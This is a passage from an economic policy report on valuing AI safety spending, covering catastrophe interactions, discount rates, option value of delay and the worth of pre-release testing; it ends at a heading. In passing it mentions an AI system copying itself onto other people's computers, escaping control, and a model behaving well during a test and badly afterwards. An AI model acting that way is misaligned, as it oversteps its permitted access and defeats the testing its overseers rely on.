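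Every project passes a cost-benefit test when assessed alone, whichever value of θ is right. At a θ of 4, the amounts people would give up to eliminate each of the seven threats separately add up to 91 percent of consumption, but they would give up only 44 percent to eliminate all seven together.

AI is not on the list. Suppose the government carries out the recommended projects and is considering an AI programme costing 1 percent of consumption. If analysts value the programme as though the government were preventing nothing else, it needs to be worth 1.4 percent of consumption at a θ of 2, and 4.4 percent at a θ of 4. They can avoid this higher threshold by assuming from the start that the other projects go ahead, but they then need to know what those projects are. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), a summary for general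 readers, warns that a full list of possible disasters may be prohibitively difficult to compile.

### Turning deaths into lost consumption

The 2015 model measures harm as lost consumption, but a pandemic can kill millions of people and leave the survivors about as rich as before. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, use the VSL to put both kinds of harm on one scale. Estimates of the VSL range from 3 to 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and they use 7. They then calculate what cut in a living person's consumption would be as bad as a death:

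share of consumption left = [1 + 7 × (θ − 1)]^(1 ÷ (1 − θ))

When θ is 2, a death counts the same as a fall in consumption to one eighth of its level, a loss of 88 percent. An event that kills 5 percent of people is then as bad as a 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption.

Their world faces pandemics and also economic contractions, which cut consumption without killing anyone. In the milder scenario, a pandemic strikes every 50 years on average and kills about 4 percent of the population. In the more severe one, pandemics are twice as frequent and contractions do more damage over time. With θ at 3, people would pay these shares of consumption every year:

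| To eliminate | Milder scenario | More severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 10% | 18% |
| Economic contractions | 23% | 31% |
| Both | 29% | 38% |

About a third of the value of eliminating pandemics comes from background risk, and would disappear if contractions did.

These shares are the most that people would pay for prevention, and Martin and Pindyck cite studies that put the cost of greatly reducing pandemic risk far lower. The results also depend heavily on the VSL. Lowering it from 7 to 3 times lifetime consumption roughly halves the value of preventing pandemics. At 7 times, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck concede in the 2019 paper that adding up VSLs in this way overstates what society would pay. A revised version, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020),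 defends the VSL on the grounds that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. That defence also applies to the worked example, which lowers each person's risk by 1 in 10,000, but it would not apply to a programme that eliminated a 10 percent risk of extinction.

The model can be applied to AI because its formula depends only on the expected share of people killed each year. In the milder scenario, that share is 4 percent every 50 years, or 0.08 percent a year. Eliminating a 0.08 percent yearly chance that AI kills everyone is therefore worth the same amount, 10 percent of consumption. That chance comes to about 0.8 percent over a decade, slightly less than Ord's estimate for AI. The payment would continue forever and would have to eliminate the risk permanently. It includes nothing extra for the loss of humanity.

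### Other threats and the worth of AI safety

In Martin and Pindyck's model, the threat of a depression makes preventing deaths more valuable, because they treat a death as a fixed percentage loss of consumption, which reduces wellbeing more when people are poor. Jones instead assumes that people who die lose the wellbeing they would have had. A depression would make people's remaining years slightly less enjoyable, so on his assumption the threat of a depression slightly lowers the value of surviving AI.

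Other extinction threats lower the value of AI safety more clearly, because people saved from AI might die in a nuclear war instead. The effect is small if the analysis counts only people alive today. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 3.3 percent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent from nuclear war, although he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. These two existential risks total about 0.3 percent per decade. Even if every such catastrophe killed everyone, a decade of that risk would lower the value in the worked example only from $479 billion to about $477 billion.

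The effect can be very large if future generations count. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models people who care about their descendants as much as themselves. In a population of constant size, births offset individual deaths but cannot offset extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 1 percent, humanity can expect to last about 100 more years; at 0.1 percent, it can expect about 1,000. Surviving a one-time danger from AI is therefore worth roughly ten times as much at the lower risk. This means that preventing nuclear war and making AI safe each increase the value of the other, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's model preventing one threat makes preventing the next less valuable.

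Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging a high risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk, such as safety research or a pause in dangerous AI development, because these also give people a longer future to care about.

Some projects also protect against more than one threat. Martin and Pindyck suggest combining nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism into a single threat if one policy would prevent both. Faster vaccine production, for example, would help against both natural pandemics and a virus designed with AI. An analyst should include both benefits but count the cost only once.

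### Spending shares do not add up

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate that society would give up 70 percent or more of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction from AI. Adding 10 percent for pandemics and 23 percent for economic contractions brings the total to 103 percent. If each payment came out of the consumption left after the others, the total would be 79 percent. This method is correct when θ is 1, but people would pay less when θ is higher.

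Spending as much as Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP would also raise the benefits that other government projects need to justify their cost. Jones assumes θ is 2, which means that people who had given up that much would value each remaining dollar 41 percent more. A road safety project that returned $1.30 in benefits per dollar at today's values would no longer be worth funding.

### When the simple formula works

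For a programme that is small relative to GDP, the effect on the value of a dollar is negligible. These figures treat all of GDP, about $31 trillion, as available for consumption:

| Spending in one year | Share of GDP | Rise in the value of a dollar if θ = 2 | If θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| $310 billion | 1% | 2% | 4% |
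| $3.1 trillion | 10% | 23% | 52% |
| $4.9 trillion | 15.8% | 41% | 99% |

Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.13 percent of GDP, so they can safely use the simple formula. Even if the package cost 1 percent of GDP, the correction to the formula would be tiny compared with the 25-fold disagreement about how much risk each dollar removes.

Small projects can add up to a large one. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in the working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine a very long list of identical threats, each worth slightly more to prevent than it costs. Preventing them all would reduce consumption almost to zero. When θ is 2, the government should stop after 17 projects if each costs 1.5 percent of consumption and is worth 2 percent, and after about 830 if each costs 0.03 percent and is worth 0.04 percent. Total spending in both cases is between a fifth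 and a quarter of consumption, so dividing a budget into smaller projects does not avoid the problem.

How much this matters depends on θ. When θ is exactly 1, Martin and Pindyck find that the interactions cancel out and governments can assess even large projects one at a time, provided each project's cost is a share of the consumption that remains. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, assumes this value in its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, although the guidance also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. When θ is below 1, the effect reverses, and preventing one catastrophe makes preventing the next more valuable. Martin and Pindyck take their values of 2 and above from research on finance and the wider economy, but they acknowledge that a θ above 1 conflicts with evidence that the VSL rises more slowly than income. Lashkari calculated a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8 from similar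 evidence. The dispute hardly matters for a $10 billion AI programme, but a government planning to spend 10 percent of GDP would have to settle it first.

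## Which discount rate to use for a catastrophe that may be near

Governments pay for AI safety now, but the catastrophe it might prevent would come later. The result of a cost-benefit analysis therefore depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts scale down future costs and benefits. The rate matters far less for an AI catastrophe that could come within ten years than for climate change, where much of the harm lies a century or more ahead and the choice of rate can decide the argument.

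### Two reasons to discount

People generally prefer to consume sooner rather than later, partly from impatience and partly because they expect to be richer in the future. Economists often measure this preference by the inflation-adjusted interest rate that savers accept on safe government bonds.

The other reason is that public spending can displace private investment. If $10 billion would have earned 7 percent a year in private businesses, it would have grown to $19.7 billion in ten years. A government that takes the money should produce at least $19.7 billion in benefits by that date. American Action Forum, a policy institute, quotes the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which calls the two measures the "social rate of time preference" and the average before-tax return to private capital.

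The higher rate is right only if the money comes out of investment. An analyst can instead count the lost investment as a larger cost and discount everything at the lower rate. At 3 percent, the $19.7 billion has a present value of $14.6 billion, which replaces $10 billion as the programme's cost. If only a fifth of the money came out of investment and the rest out of consumption, the cost would be $10.9 billion.

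A government that discounted costs but not lives would always have a reason to wait, which is a problem for people who object to discounting lives at all because a death in 2036 is as bad as a death today. The government could invest its $10 billion for a year, have $10.3 billion to spend on saving people, and then have the same reason to wait another year. An AI catastrophe might happen while it waited.

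### The American rates

The US government's discount rate has varied widely. According to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), a study for the British Treasury, the government based its rate on past bond yields in 1969 and got a little under 5 percent. In 1972 it switched to the return on private investment and chose 10 percent, which it lowered to 7 percent in 1992.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 kept a 7 percent discount rate for rules that displace investment and added a 3 percent rate for rules that displace consumption. The 3 percent rate was the average real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds over the previous thirty years. Agencies had to report results at both rates.

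By 2023 bond yields had been low for years, so the same average gave a much lower rate. Febrizio and colleagues record that OMB proposed 1.7 percent in its draft and chose 2 percent in the final version. The extra 0.3 points adjusted for how the government measures inflation. OMB also dropped the 7 percent rate. The American Action Forum accepted that updating a decades-old calculation was defensible but had concerns about the new rate.

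The 2 percent rate lasted little more than a year. In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which told OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. The order also required agencies to eliminate ten regulations for each new one they issue, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). Freeman and Groom confirm that 3 and 7 percent were in force again at the end of June 2026. They point out that American agencies now use a rate based partly on data from before 1975 and on no data from after 2003. OMB (2026) issued new discount rates in March 2026, but only for purposes such as deciding whether to lease or buy, not for regulatory analysis or cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

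The worked example is a spending programme, so it might fall under Circular A-94 instead of A-4, because A-94 covers federal programmes. Freeman and Groom report that the 2025 order voided the 2023 version of A-94 too. An agency might then have to go back to the 1992 version, whose standard rate is 7 percent.

The legality of revoking the 2023 Circular A-4 is open to dispute. OMB (2023) issued that version after public comment, external peer review and review by other agencies, and tied it to the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which requires reports on the costs and benefits of regulation. An opponent can argue that OMB had to repeat those steps before revoking it. The administration can reply that the 2003 version went through similar steps, and that a president may direct how agencies analyse their own rules. The reply seems a stronger defence of the president's power to give instructions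 than of a discount rate that leaves out two decades of data. A company or campaign group could raise the issue in a lawsuit over a particular rule.

### The worked example at each rate

The programme in the worked example is worth $479 billion before discounting. Its present value depends on when the catastrophe would come:

| Catastrophe comes in | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% | 2% result ÷ 7% result |
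|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $434 billion | $414 billion | $342 billion | 1.3 |
| 10 years | $393 billion | $357 billion | $244 billion | 1.6 |
| 20 years | $323 billion | $265 billion | $124 billion | 2.6 |
| 100 years | $66 billion | $25 billion | $0.55 billion | 120 |

The estimated benefit of preventing a catastrophe ten years away is only 1.6 times as large at the lowest of these rates as at the highest. The ratio reaches two only if the catastrophe is more than 14 years away. Shulman and Thornley's use of 7 percent instead of the lowest rate therefore reduces the estimated benefit of their package much less than it would for a programme to protect people in the 2120s, whose benefit would be divided by 120.

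The date of the catastrophe matters about as much as the rate. At 7 percent, moving it from 5 years away to 20 years away cuts the benefit by nearly two thirds. When the date is uncertain, the analyst should discount the benefit for each possible date and then average the results. If 5 and 20 years are equally likely, the programme is worth $233 billion at 7 percent, while discounting over the average wait of 12.5 years would give $206 billion.

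A similar calculation explains why some governments use lower rates for the distant future. Suppose officials think the right rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent. Over ten years, averaging the two discount factors gives the same result as a rate of 2.8 percent. Over a hundred years, the 5 percent case adds almost nothing to the average, and the equivalent rate falls to 1.7 percent. Since 2003, Britain has used a rate that declines in this way, but only for effects more than thirty years ahead. The lower rates matter for nuclear waste and climate change, but they make hardly any difference for anyone who expects dangerous AI before the 2050s.

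### A value of life that rises over time

The table keeps the VSL at $14.1 million, but HHS expects it to rise by about 1.1 percent a year as incomes grow. That offsets part of the discount:

net discount rate ≈ discount rate − growth of the VSL

The 2 percent rate becomes about 0.9 percent, 3 percent becomes 1.9 percent, and 7 percent becomes 5.8 percent. For a catastrophe in ten years, the worked example is then worth $440 billion, $399 billion or $272 billion, each 12 percent higher than in the table. Over a century the same growth would triple the benefit.

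Britain long built this adjustment into the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) gave a standard rate of 3.5 percent and a rate of 1.5 percent for effects on life and health. The lower rate leaves out the 2 percentage points that reflect growing wealth. The Treasury reasoned that as people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them but an extra year of life does not. At 1.5 percent, the worked example would be worth $413 billion at ten years.

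Freeman and Groom recommended abolishing the special discount rate for health and instead raising the money value of health by about 2 percent a year, which gives almost the same present value. Their method is easier to check because it separates the discount rate from the growth in the value of health. An analyst who used the 1.5 percent health rate and also let the VSL grow would count that growth twice.

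### Growth and the Ramsey rule

The British rate comes from a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption per person

An extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer, and θ measures how quickly its value falls. Faster growth therefore makes a future dollar worth less than one today. In the February guidance, the Treasury set impatience at 0.5 percent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, which gives a discount rate of 2.5 percent. It then added 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk, bringing the rate to 3.5 percent.

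Freeman and Groom thought the 2 percent growth figure was out of date because it described the years from 1949 to 1999. They preferred 1.5 percent, with a θ of 1.25.

An AI boom would raise the rate a great deal. If AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, a θ of 2 would give a discount rate of 20.5 percent, and a catastrophe ten years away would shrink to less than a sixth of its undiscounted value. It would be strange if the prospect of enormous wealth made survival worth so little. The explanation is that the calculation has left the VSL at today's level, although people with far more money would pay far more for safety. Including that growth gives:

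net discount rate ≈ impatience + (θ − income elasticity of the VSL) × growth

| Income elasticity of the VSL | Net discount rate | Benefit of the worked example at ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the VSL stays fixed) | 20.5% | $74 billion |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | $113 billion |
| 1 | 10.5% | $177 billion |
| 2 | 0.5% | $456 billion |

The table uses growth of 10 percent and a θ of 2. If the elasticity equals θ, the boom has no effect on the net rate, which then reflects only impatience. The rows with high net rates combine a high θ from finance research with a low elasticity from VSL research, although Lashkari's formula implies that the two should be close. With Freeman and Groom's θ of 1.25 and an elasticity of 1, the net rate is 3 percent even in the boom, and the worked example is worth $357 billion.

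An agency that raised its discount rate because it expected an AI boom would therefore need to raise its VSL too. For projects that might change the economy's growth rate, Freeman and Groom think that no standard discount rate is suitable and that officials should instead work out directly how each possible future would affect people's wellbeing.

### The Green Book's allowance for catastrophe

The 1 percentage point that the British Treasury added to its discount rate for catastrophic risk, known as L, raises a problem specific to this subject. The Treasury described L as allowing for unpredictable risks that project analysis normally leaves out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. L also included a small premium because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well.

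Discounting later benefits for the risk of catastrophe makes sense for a bridge. A disaster could destroy the town in 2040, and then nobody would cross the bridge in 2041, so the later benefits should count for a little less. A programme to prevent the disaster is different because it reduces the same risk that lowers the bridge's value.

Suppose officials became convinced that AI had added 5 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and they raised L from 1 to 6 percent. The discount rate would rise from 3.5 to 8.5 percent. In the worked example, the programme would still lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, but its value for a catastrophe ten years away would fall from $340 billion to $212 billion, so the greater danger would lead the government to spend less on preventing it.

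The calculation is circular because it uses the chance of catastrophe to reduce the value of preventing that catastrophe. It also counts the risk twice, because the 1 in 10,000 is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe ten years from now and already allows for everything that might happen earlier. An analyst should include the risk from AI in the benefits and remove it from the discount rate. Other threats to survival can stay in the discount rate, provided the estimate of the risk reduction does not already allow for them.

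The error is modest with L at its official value. Removing the whole 1 percentage point raises the figure in the worked example from $340 billion to $375 billion. Freeman and Groom found that L combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk of projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. The Treasury never claimed that civilisation had a 1 percent chance of ending each year, which would mean a 63 percent chance over a century.

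Freeman and Groom proposed keeping the 1 percentage point but redefining it purely as a premium for the tendency of most public projects to pay off when people are already doing well. They dealt with rare disasters separately, by subtracting half a percentage point from the rate given by the Ramsey rule. The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors poor gives people a reason to save, which lowers interest rates, whereas the risk of one that leaves no survivors raises rates because savings would be useless.

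They also recommended a special rate of 1.5 percent for projects that work like insurance for society, such as pandemic preparation and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. Those projects deliver most of their benefits when times are bad and people need help most.

Some AI safety spending may not belong in that group. A vaccine factory built in case of an AI-designed virus does, because it would pay off during a disaster. But research that stops an AI system from escaping control would pay off in a world where powerful AI exists and has not killed anyone. People in that world might be unusually rich, in which case the Ramsey rule would call for a higher discount rate, and the VSL would be higher too. Choosing 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent raises the result of the worked example by only 16 percent at ten years.

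The British government has since cut its main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

If the Ramsey rule roughly describes how people save, interest rates should show what investors expect from AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates would rise whether investors expected AI to bring great wealth or extinction. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. In a simple version of the argument:

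real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × growth + yearly chance of extinction

With impatience of 0.5 percent, a θ of 1 and growth of 1.5 percent, the discount rate is 2 percent. If growth were certain to be 10 percent, the rate would be 10.5 percent. With growth still at 1.5 percent, a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate to 7 percent.

When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument in an online post, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Rates have since risen but remain far below 10 percent. Freeman and Groom report that in June 2026 British inflation-protected government bonds yielded 1.7 percent over ten years and 2.2 percent over thirty.

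Those yields are good evidence that investors as a group do not confidently expect an economic explosion, but much weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI comes to about 0.1 percent a year, which would add a tenth of a percentage point to interest rates. Even a 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade would raise a ten-year yield only from 2 percent to about 3.1 percent. A 10 percent chance of the boom, with ordinary growth otherwise, would raise it to about 2.6 percent.

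Changes of that size often happen for other reasons. In November 2026 the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee's *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* noted that markets had moved towards higher American interest rates since August. The committee attributed this to stronger economic activity and the borrowing that went with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first rate rise. Some of that activity may be AI investment, but demand for data centres does not show that investors expect a catastrophe.

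Investors who expect extinction also have little chance to profit from it. They could borrow and spend the money now, but nobody will lend them much without security, and they can't collect on a correct bet after everyone has died. They gain only if other investors come to share their fears before then. Prices may therefore reflect the risk of extinction less well than they reflect risks such as inflation.

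The link between growth and interest rates is disputed too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, argues that growth may bring people new and better products as well as more of what they already buy. If a dollar in 2040 could buy a cure that no amount of money can buy today, people might save more to afford it, and interest rates could stay low despite a boom.

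*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) also finds very high rates, but for a different reason. In its model, households expect those who are wealthy when transformative AI arrives to receive a larger share of what it produces, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent. The productive return on capital does not rise to match, because households accept a lower return in exchange for a better position later. This would undermine the two American rationales, which assume that investment earns more than savers require, because the rate based on savers' behaviour could be higher than the rate based on returns to investment.

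A government that takes its discount rate from the bond market should also check why the rate has moved. If yields rose because investors feared extinction, using them to discount the benefits of preventing it would repeat the error in the Green Book's allowance for catastrophe.

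## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting to learn

The calculations so far treat AI safety as a single decision that a government makes now, with what it currently knows. But governments and companies can often wait and learn more before deciding. This matters most when a step is irreversible, meaning impossible or very costly to undo. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but not an AI system that has copied itself onto thousands of other people's computers.

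In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards irreversible steps. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this bias with a forest that could be cleared for farmland. People know roughly what the crops would be worth but much less about the value of the forest, which might hold valuable genetic information. A standard analysis compares clearing the forest now with keeping it forever, and leaves out the option of studying it for a few years and clearing it only if it holds nothing special. Arrow and Fisher, quoted in Lee's *The Stochastic Nature of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, concluded that analysts should adjust the estimated benefits of an irreversible step to account for the choices it rules out.

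The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if people can learn something before they make it. Delaying an irreversible step lets people act on what they learn in the meantime, and the gain from this is called quasi-option value. Both values are zero if nothing people might learn would change what they do.

Governments often leave the value of waiting to learn out of their cost-benefit analyses. Livermore (2013), in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, argues that American officials treat offshore oil drilling as a choice between drilling now and never drilling, although the oil will still be there in ten years.

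### The deployment example

Suppose that deploying a new AI system today brings benefits worth 100, but there is a 2 percent chance that the system is dangerous and causes a loss of 4,000:

100 − 2% × 4,000 = 20

If the only choices are now and never, the company should deploy it. Now suppose the company can wait a year, which lowers the benefits to 90. If nobody learns anything during that year, waiting is worth 90 − 80 = 10, so deploying now is still better. But if the year reveals for certain whether the system is dangerous, the company will deploy it only if it is safe:

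98% × 90 = 88.2

Waiting is then worth more than four times as much as deploying now. The quasi-option value, which is how much learning adds to the value of waiting, is 88.2 − 10 = 78.2.

No real test gives a certain answer. If a test catches only some dangerous systems and never raises a false alarm, the value becomes:

value of waiting = 10 + 78.2 × share of dangerous systems caught

This exceeds 20 if the test catches more than about 13 percent of dangerous systems, so even a test that misses six out of every seven justifies a year's wait. False alarms raise the detection rate needed to justify waiting. A test that catches half of the dangerous systems is worth waiting for only if it wrongly rejects fewer than a third of the safe ones.

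The result also depends on how likely the danger is. If the probability is below about 0.26 percent, the company should deploy now, even if waiting a year would show for certain whether the danger is real. If the probability is 2 percent and each year of delay costs another 10, it is worth waiting almost eight years for a certain answer.

These numbers are invented, and the assumed cost of delay is high. If the 4,000 stands for the lives of all 340 million Americans at $14.1 million each, a year's delay costs about $12 trillion. That is more than a third of US GDP, whereas the earlier illustration of a rule that slows AI assumed a loss of 1 percent.

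### Two kinds of option value

Economists who study business investment use a related measure, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out in a 1994 book. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which it gives up when it builds. Their measure is the value of the best plan when waiting is possible minus the value of the best plan when the choice is now or never. In the deployment example, that is 88.2 − 20 = 68.2.

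Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* why the two figures differ. Quasi-option value is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net gain from being able to wait, so it subtracts what the company gives up by not deploying now. The gap of 10 is what the company would lose if it waited a year and learned nothing. Fisher argued that the two measures were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate refuted this in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*.

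The name "quasi-option value" can still mislead an analyst. The OECD defines it as the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate choices, which gives 68.2 here instead of Traeger's 78.2. The right decision is the same under both definitions, because deploying now is best only if its expected value, 20, exceeds the whole value of waiting, 88.2.

Few studies have estimated quasi-option value for real decisions. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. It could matter more for AI, where the possible loss is much larger relative to the cost of a short delay.

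### Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption

Lashkari pointed out that Jones's model has no room for learning, although people decide how far to adopt AI while they are still finding out how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model that process. In their economy, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses that lead to a disaster. Every sector using it then suffers continuing damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. They assume that:

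- the damage is proportional to the technology's capabilities;
- if a disaster is coming, it strikes at random, at a constant average rate;
- people become more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster, and they learn equally fast however many sectors have switched;
- people care only about average outcomes, so any caution in the results does not come from a dislike of risk.

A sector should switch when:

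extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss

In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take 20 years on average to arrive, so the chance of one in the first year is about 1 percent. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to 8.4 percent, and after 40 years to 3.3 percent.

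The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because faster progress makes a future disaster worse and reduces the loss from a short delay, since so much of the benefit lies far in the future.

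Both periods depend heavily on the inputs. Changing one number at a time in their rule gives:

| Case | Years until every sector has switched |
|---|---|
| Technology improves by 2.6% a year | About 40 |
| Technology improves by 3.8% a year | Almost 60 |
| 3.8% a year, with a discount rate of 7% instead of 4% | About 20 |
| 3.8% a year, with a disaster arriving after 2 years on average instead of 20 | About 13 |

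The discount rate matters so much because 4 percent is barely above the 3.8 percent growth rate. At 4 percent, a permanent loss that grows at 3.8 percent a year has a present value of 500 times the first year's loss, compared with about 31 times at 7 percent. The last row shows the effect of faster learning. If a disaster would come quickly, a few years without one are strong evidence that none is coming.

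The model does not cover extinction directly, because its disasters reduce output but do not kill people. It also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so the first sectors to adopt it gain almost nothing, whereas many companies already find AI useful. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, adoption should still be gradual, but faster progress should speed it up rather than slow it down.

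In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is AI-made disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax on using the technology would fix the timing if it could differ by sector. A single tax for all sectors can slow adoption but can't change the order. If governments can't tax each sector separately, they can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen and let the other sectors choose when to adopt it.

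### The case against waiting

Delay can also do irreversible harm, because people who die of a disease this year gain nothing from a cure that arrives next year. In an earlier illustration, a year's delay caused 300,000 extra American deaths from disease. If there is a 1 percent chance that a new system would kill everyone, a year of testing would have to catch about 9 percent of dangerous systems to save as many Americans as the delay killed. That requirement is modest, but at a risk of 0.1 percent, the testing would have to catch 88 percent.

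Regulation can also be hard to undo. Companies can't recover what they spend on complying with a rule that turns out to be pointless, and research teams that move abroad may not return. The OECD describes a similar trade-off in climate policy, where delaying controls can avoid wasted spending but allows more irreversible warming.

Suppose that if the company in the deployment example waits, a less careful rival might deploy a similar system with a 4 percent chance of disaster. The rival's system would be worth 100 − 160 = −60 to society. Waiting for a conclusive answer is better than deploying now only if the chance of the rival going first is below 46 percent. If the rival's system were no more dangerous than the company's own, waiting would not make society worse off, though the company could lose its business.

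Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason, writing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks American companies have room for some delay. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, whose work Jones cites, make a different argument for speed. They suggest humanity may be advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend much on reducing them. If so, faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. This argument is weaker if AI is the source of both the growth and the danger, because speeding up would then leave less time to make AI safe.

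The most serious objection to waiting is that some learning comes only from use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn equally fast whether or not they adopt the technology, but acknowledge that early use could teach them more or raise the risk. A company that withholds a system for a year without studying it gets the value of 10, not 88.2. Releasing the system to a few customers would reveal many ordinary faults while limiting the harm they do. It offers much less protection against a system that could escape control, because one careless customer might be enough to let it escape.

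### Real options in Circular A-4

The same theory can support delaying either AI deployment or AI regulation, because companies choose when to deploy and agencies choose when to regulate.

*OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Bolten, 2003), the version now in force, covers "real options", the general name for Dixit and Pindyck's approach, in its guidance on uncertainty. An agency that lacks data may consider delaying a rule to gather more. If waiting would reduce the uncertainty and some costs are irreversible, such as money sunk in new equipment, the agency can put a value on the option to delay and count it as a cost of acting now. It must also analyse how the delay could harm health, safety and the environment.

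OMB's 2023 draft gave more attention to irreversible harm, warning that delaying a rule may be especially costly when the rule protects against such harm. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, quoted this warning in its public comment, *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*. The centre welcomed real options analysis but objected that the draft confined it to too few situations. It thought agencies should consider deferral much more widely, because they nearly always have some choice about when to regulate.

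In the deployment example, suppose an agency could require a year of testing, at a cost of 10. Studying the matter for a year first would save the 10 if the rule proved unnecessary, but companies could deploy the system in the meantime, with an expected loss of 80. Under the 2003 guidance, the agency should count the value of being able to delay the rule, but here the harm from delay is much larger. A temporary rule would also preserve more options than an untested deployment, because the agency can repeal a waiting period that turns out to be useless.

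### What testing is worth

A government can learn about AI models by testing them before companies release them. The value of a test depends on what people would do without it, as the deployment example shows when the chance of danger changes:

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Best choice without a test | With a year-long test that is always right | With a year-long test that catches half |
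|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Deploy now (96) | Deploy now (96) | Deploy now (96) |
| 2% | Deploy now (20) | Wait and test (88.2) | Wait and test (49.1) |
| 5% | Never deploy (0) | Wait and test (85.5) | Never deploy (0) |

At 0.1 percent, even a perfect test is not worth a year's delay, though it would add 3.9 if it gave its answer immediately. At 2 percent, a test that catches half of the dangerous systems is worth 29.1. At 5 percent, the same test is worth nothing, because a system that passes it is still too dangerous to deploy. If officials trusted the result and deployed the system anyway, they would take an expected loss of about 12 that refusing would have avoided, so a weak test can do harm when people trust it too much.

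At 5 percent, a reliable test also helps the company, which could not deploy the system without one. Testing can speed up the use of safe systems as well as stop dangerous ones.

For a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans, the value of testing one model is roughly:

chance the model is dangerous × chance the test catches it × chance that someone acts on the result × $4.8 quadrillion

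If those chances are 1 in 10,000, 10 percent and 50 percent, the test lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 200,000 and is worth about $24 billion, far more than any government spends on testing AI. False alarms reduce that value. If the test wrongly delayed 1 in 100 safe models for three months, and each delay cut economic output by 1 percent during that time, the expected cost would be about $0.8 billion per model.

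The value of testing a model depends partly on the chance that someone acts on the result, which is easy to neglect. If a government discovers a danger but can neither stop the model nor persuade the company to stop it, the information is worth nothing for that decision. Amodei proposes both mandatory testing, by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and government power to block a model's release or its use inside the company.

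Lifland supports both measures but expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle them. That weakness also makes the 10 percent figure uncertain, since a model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

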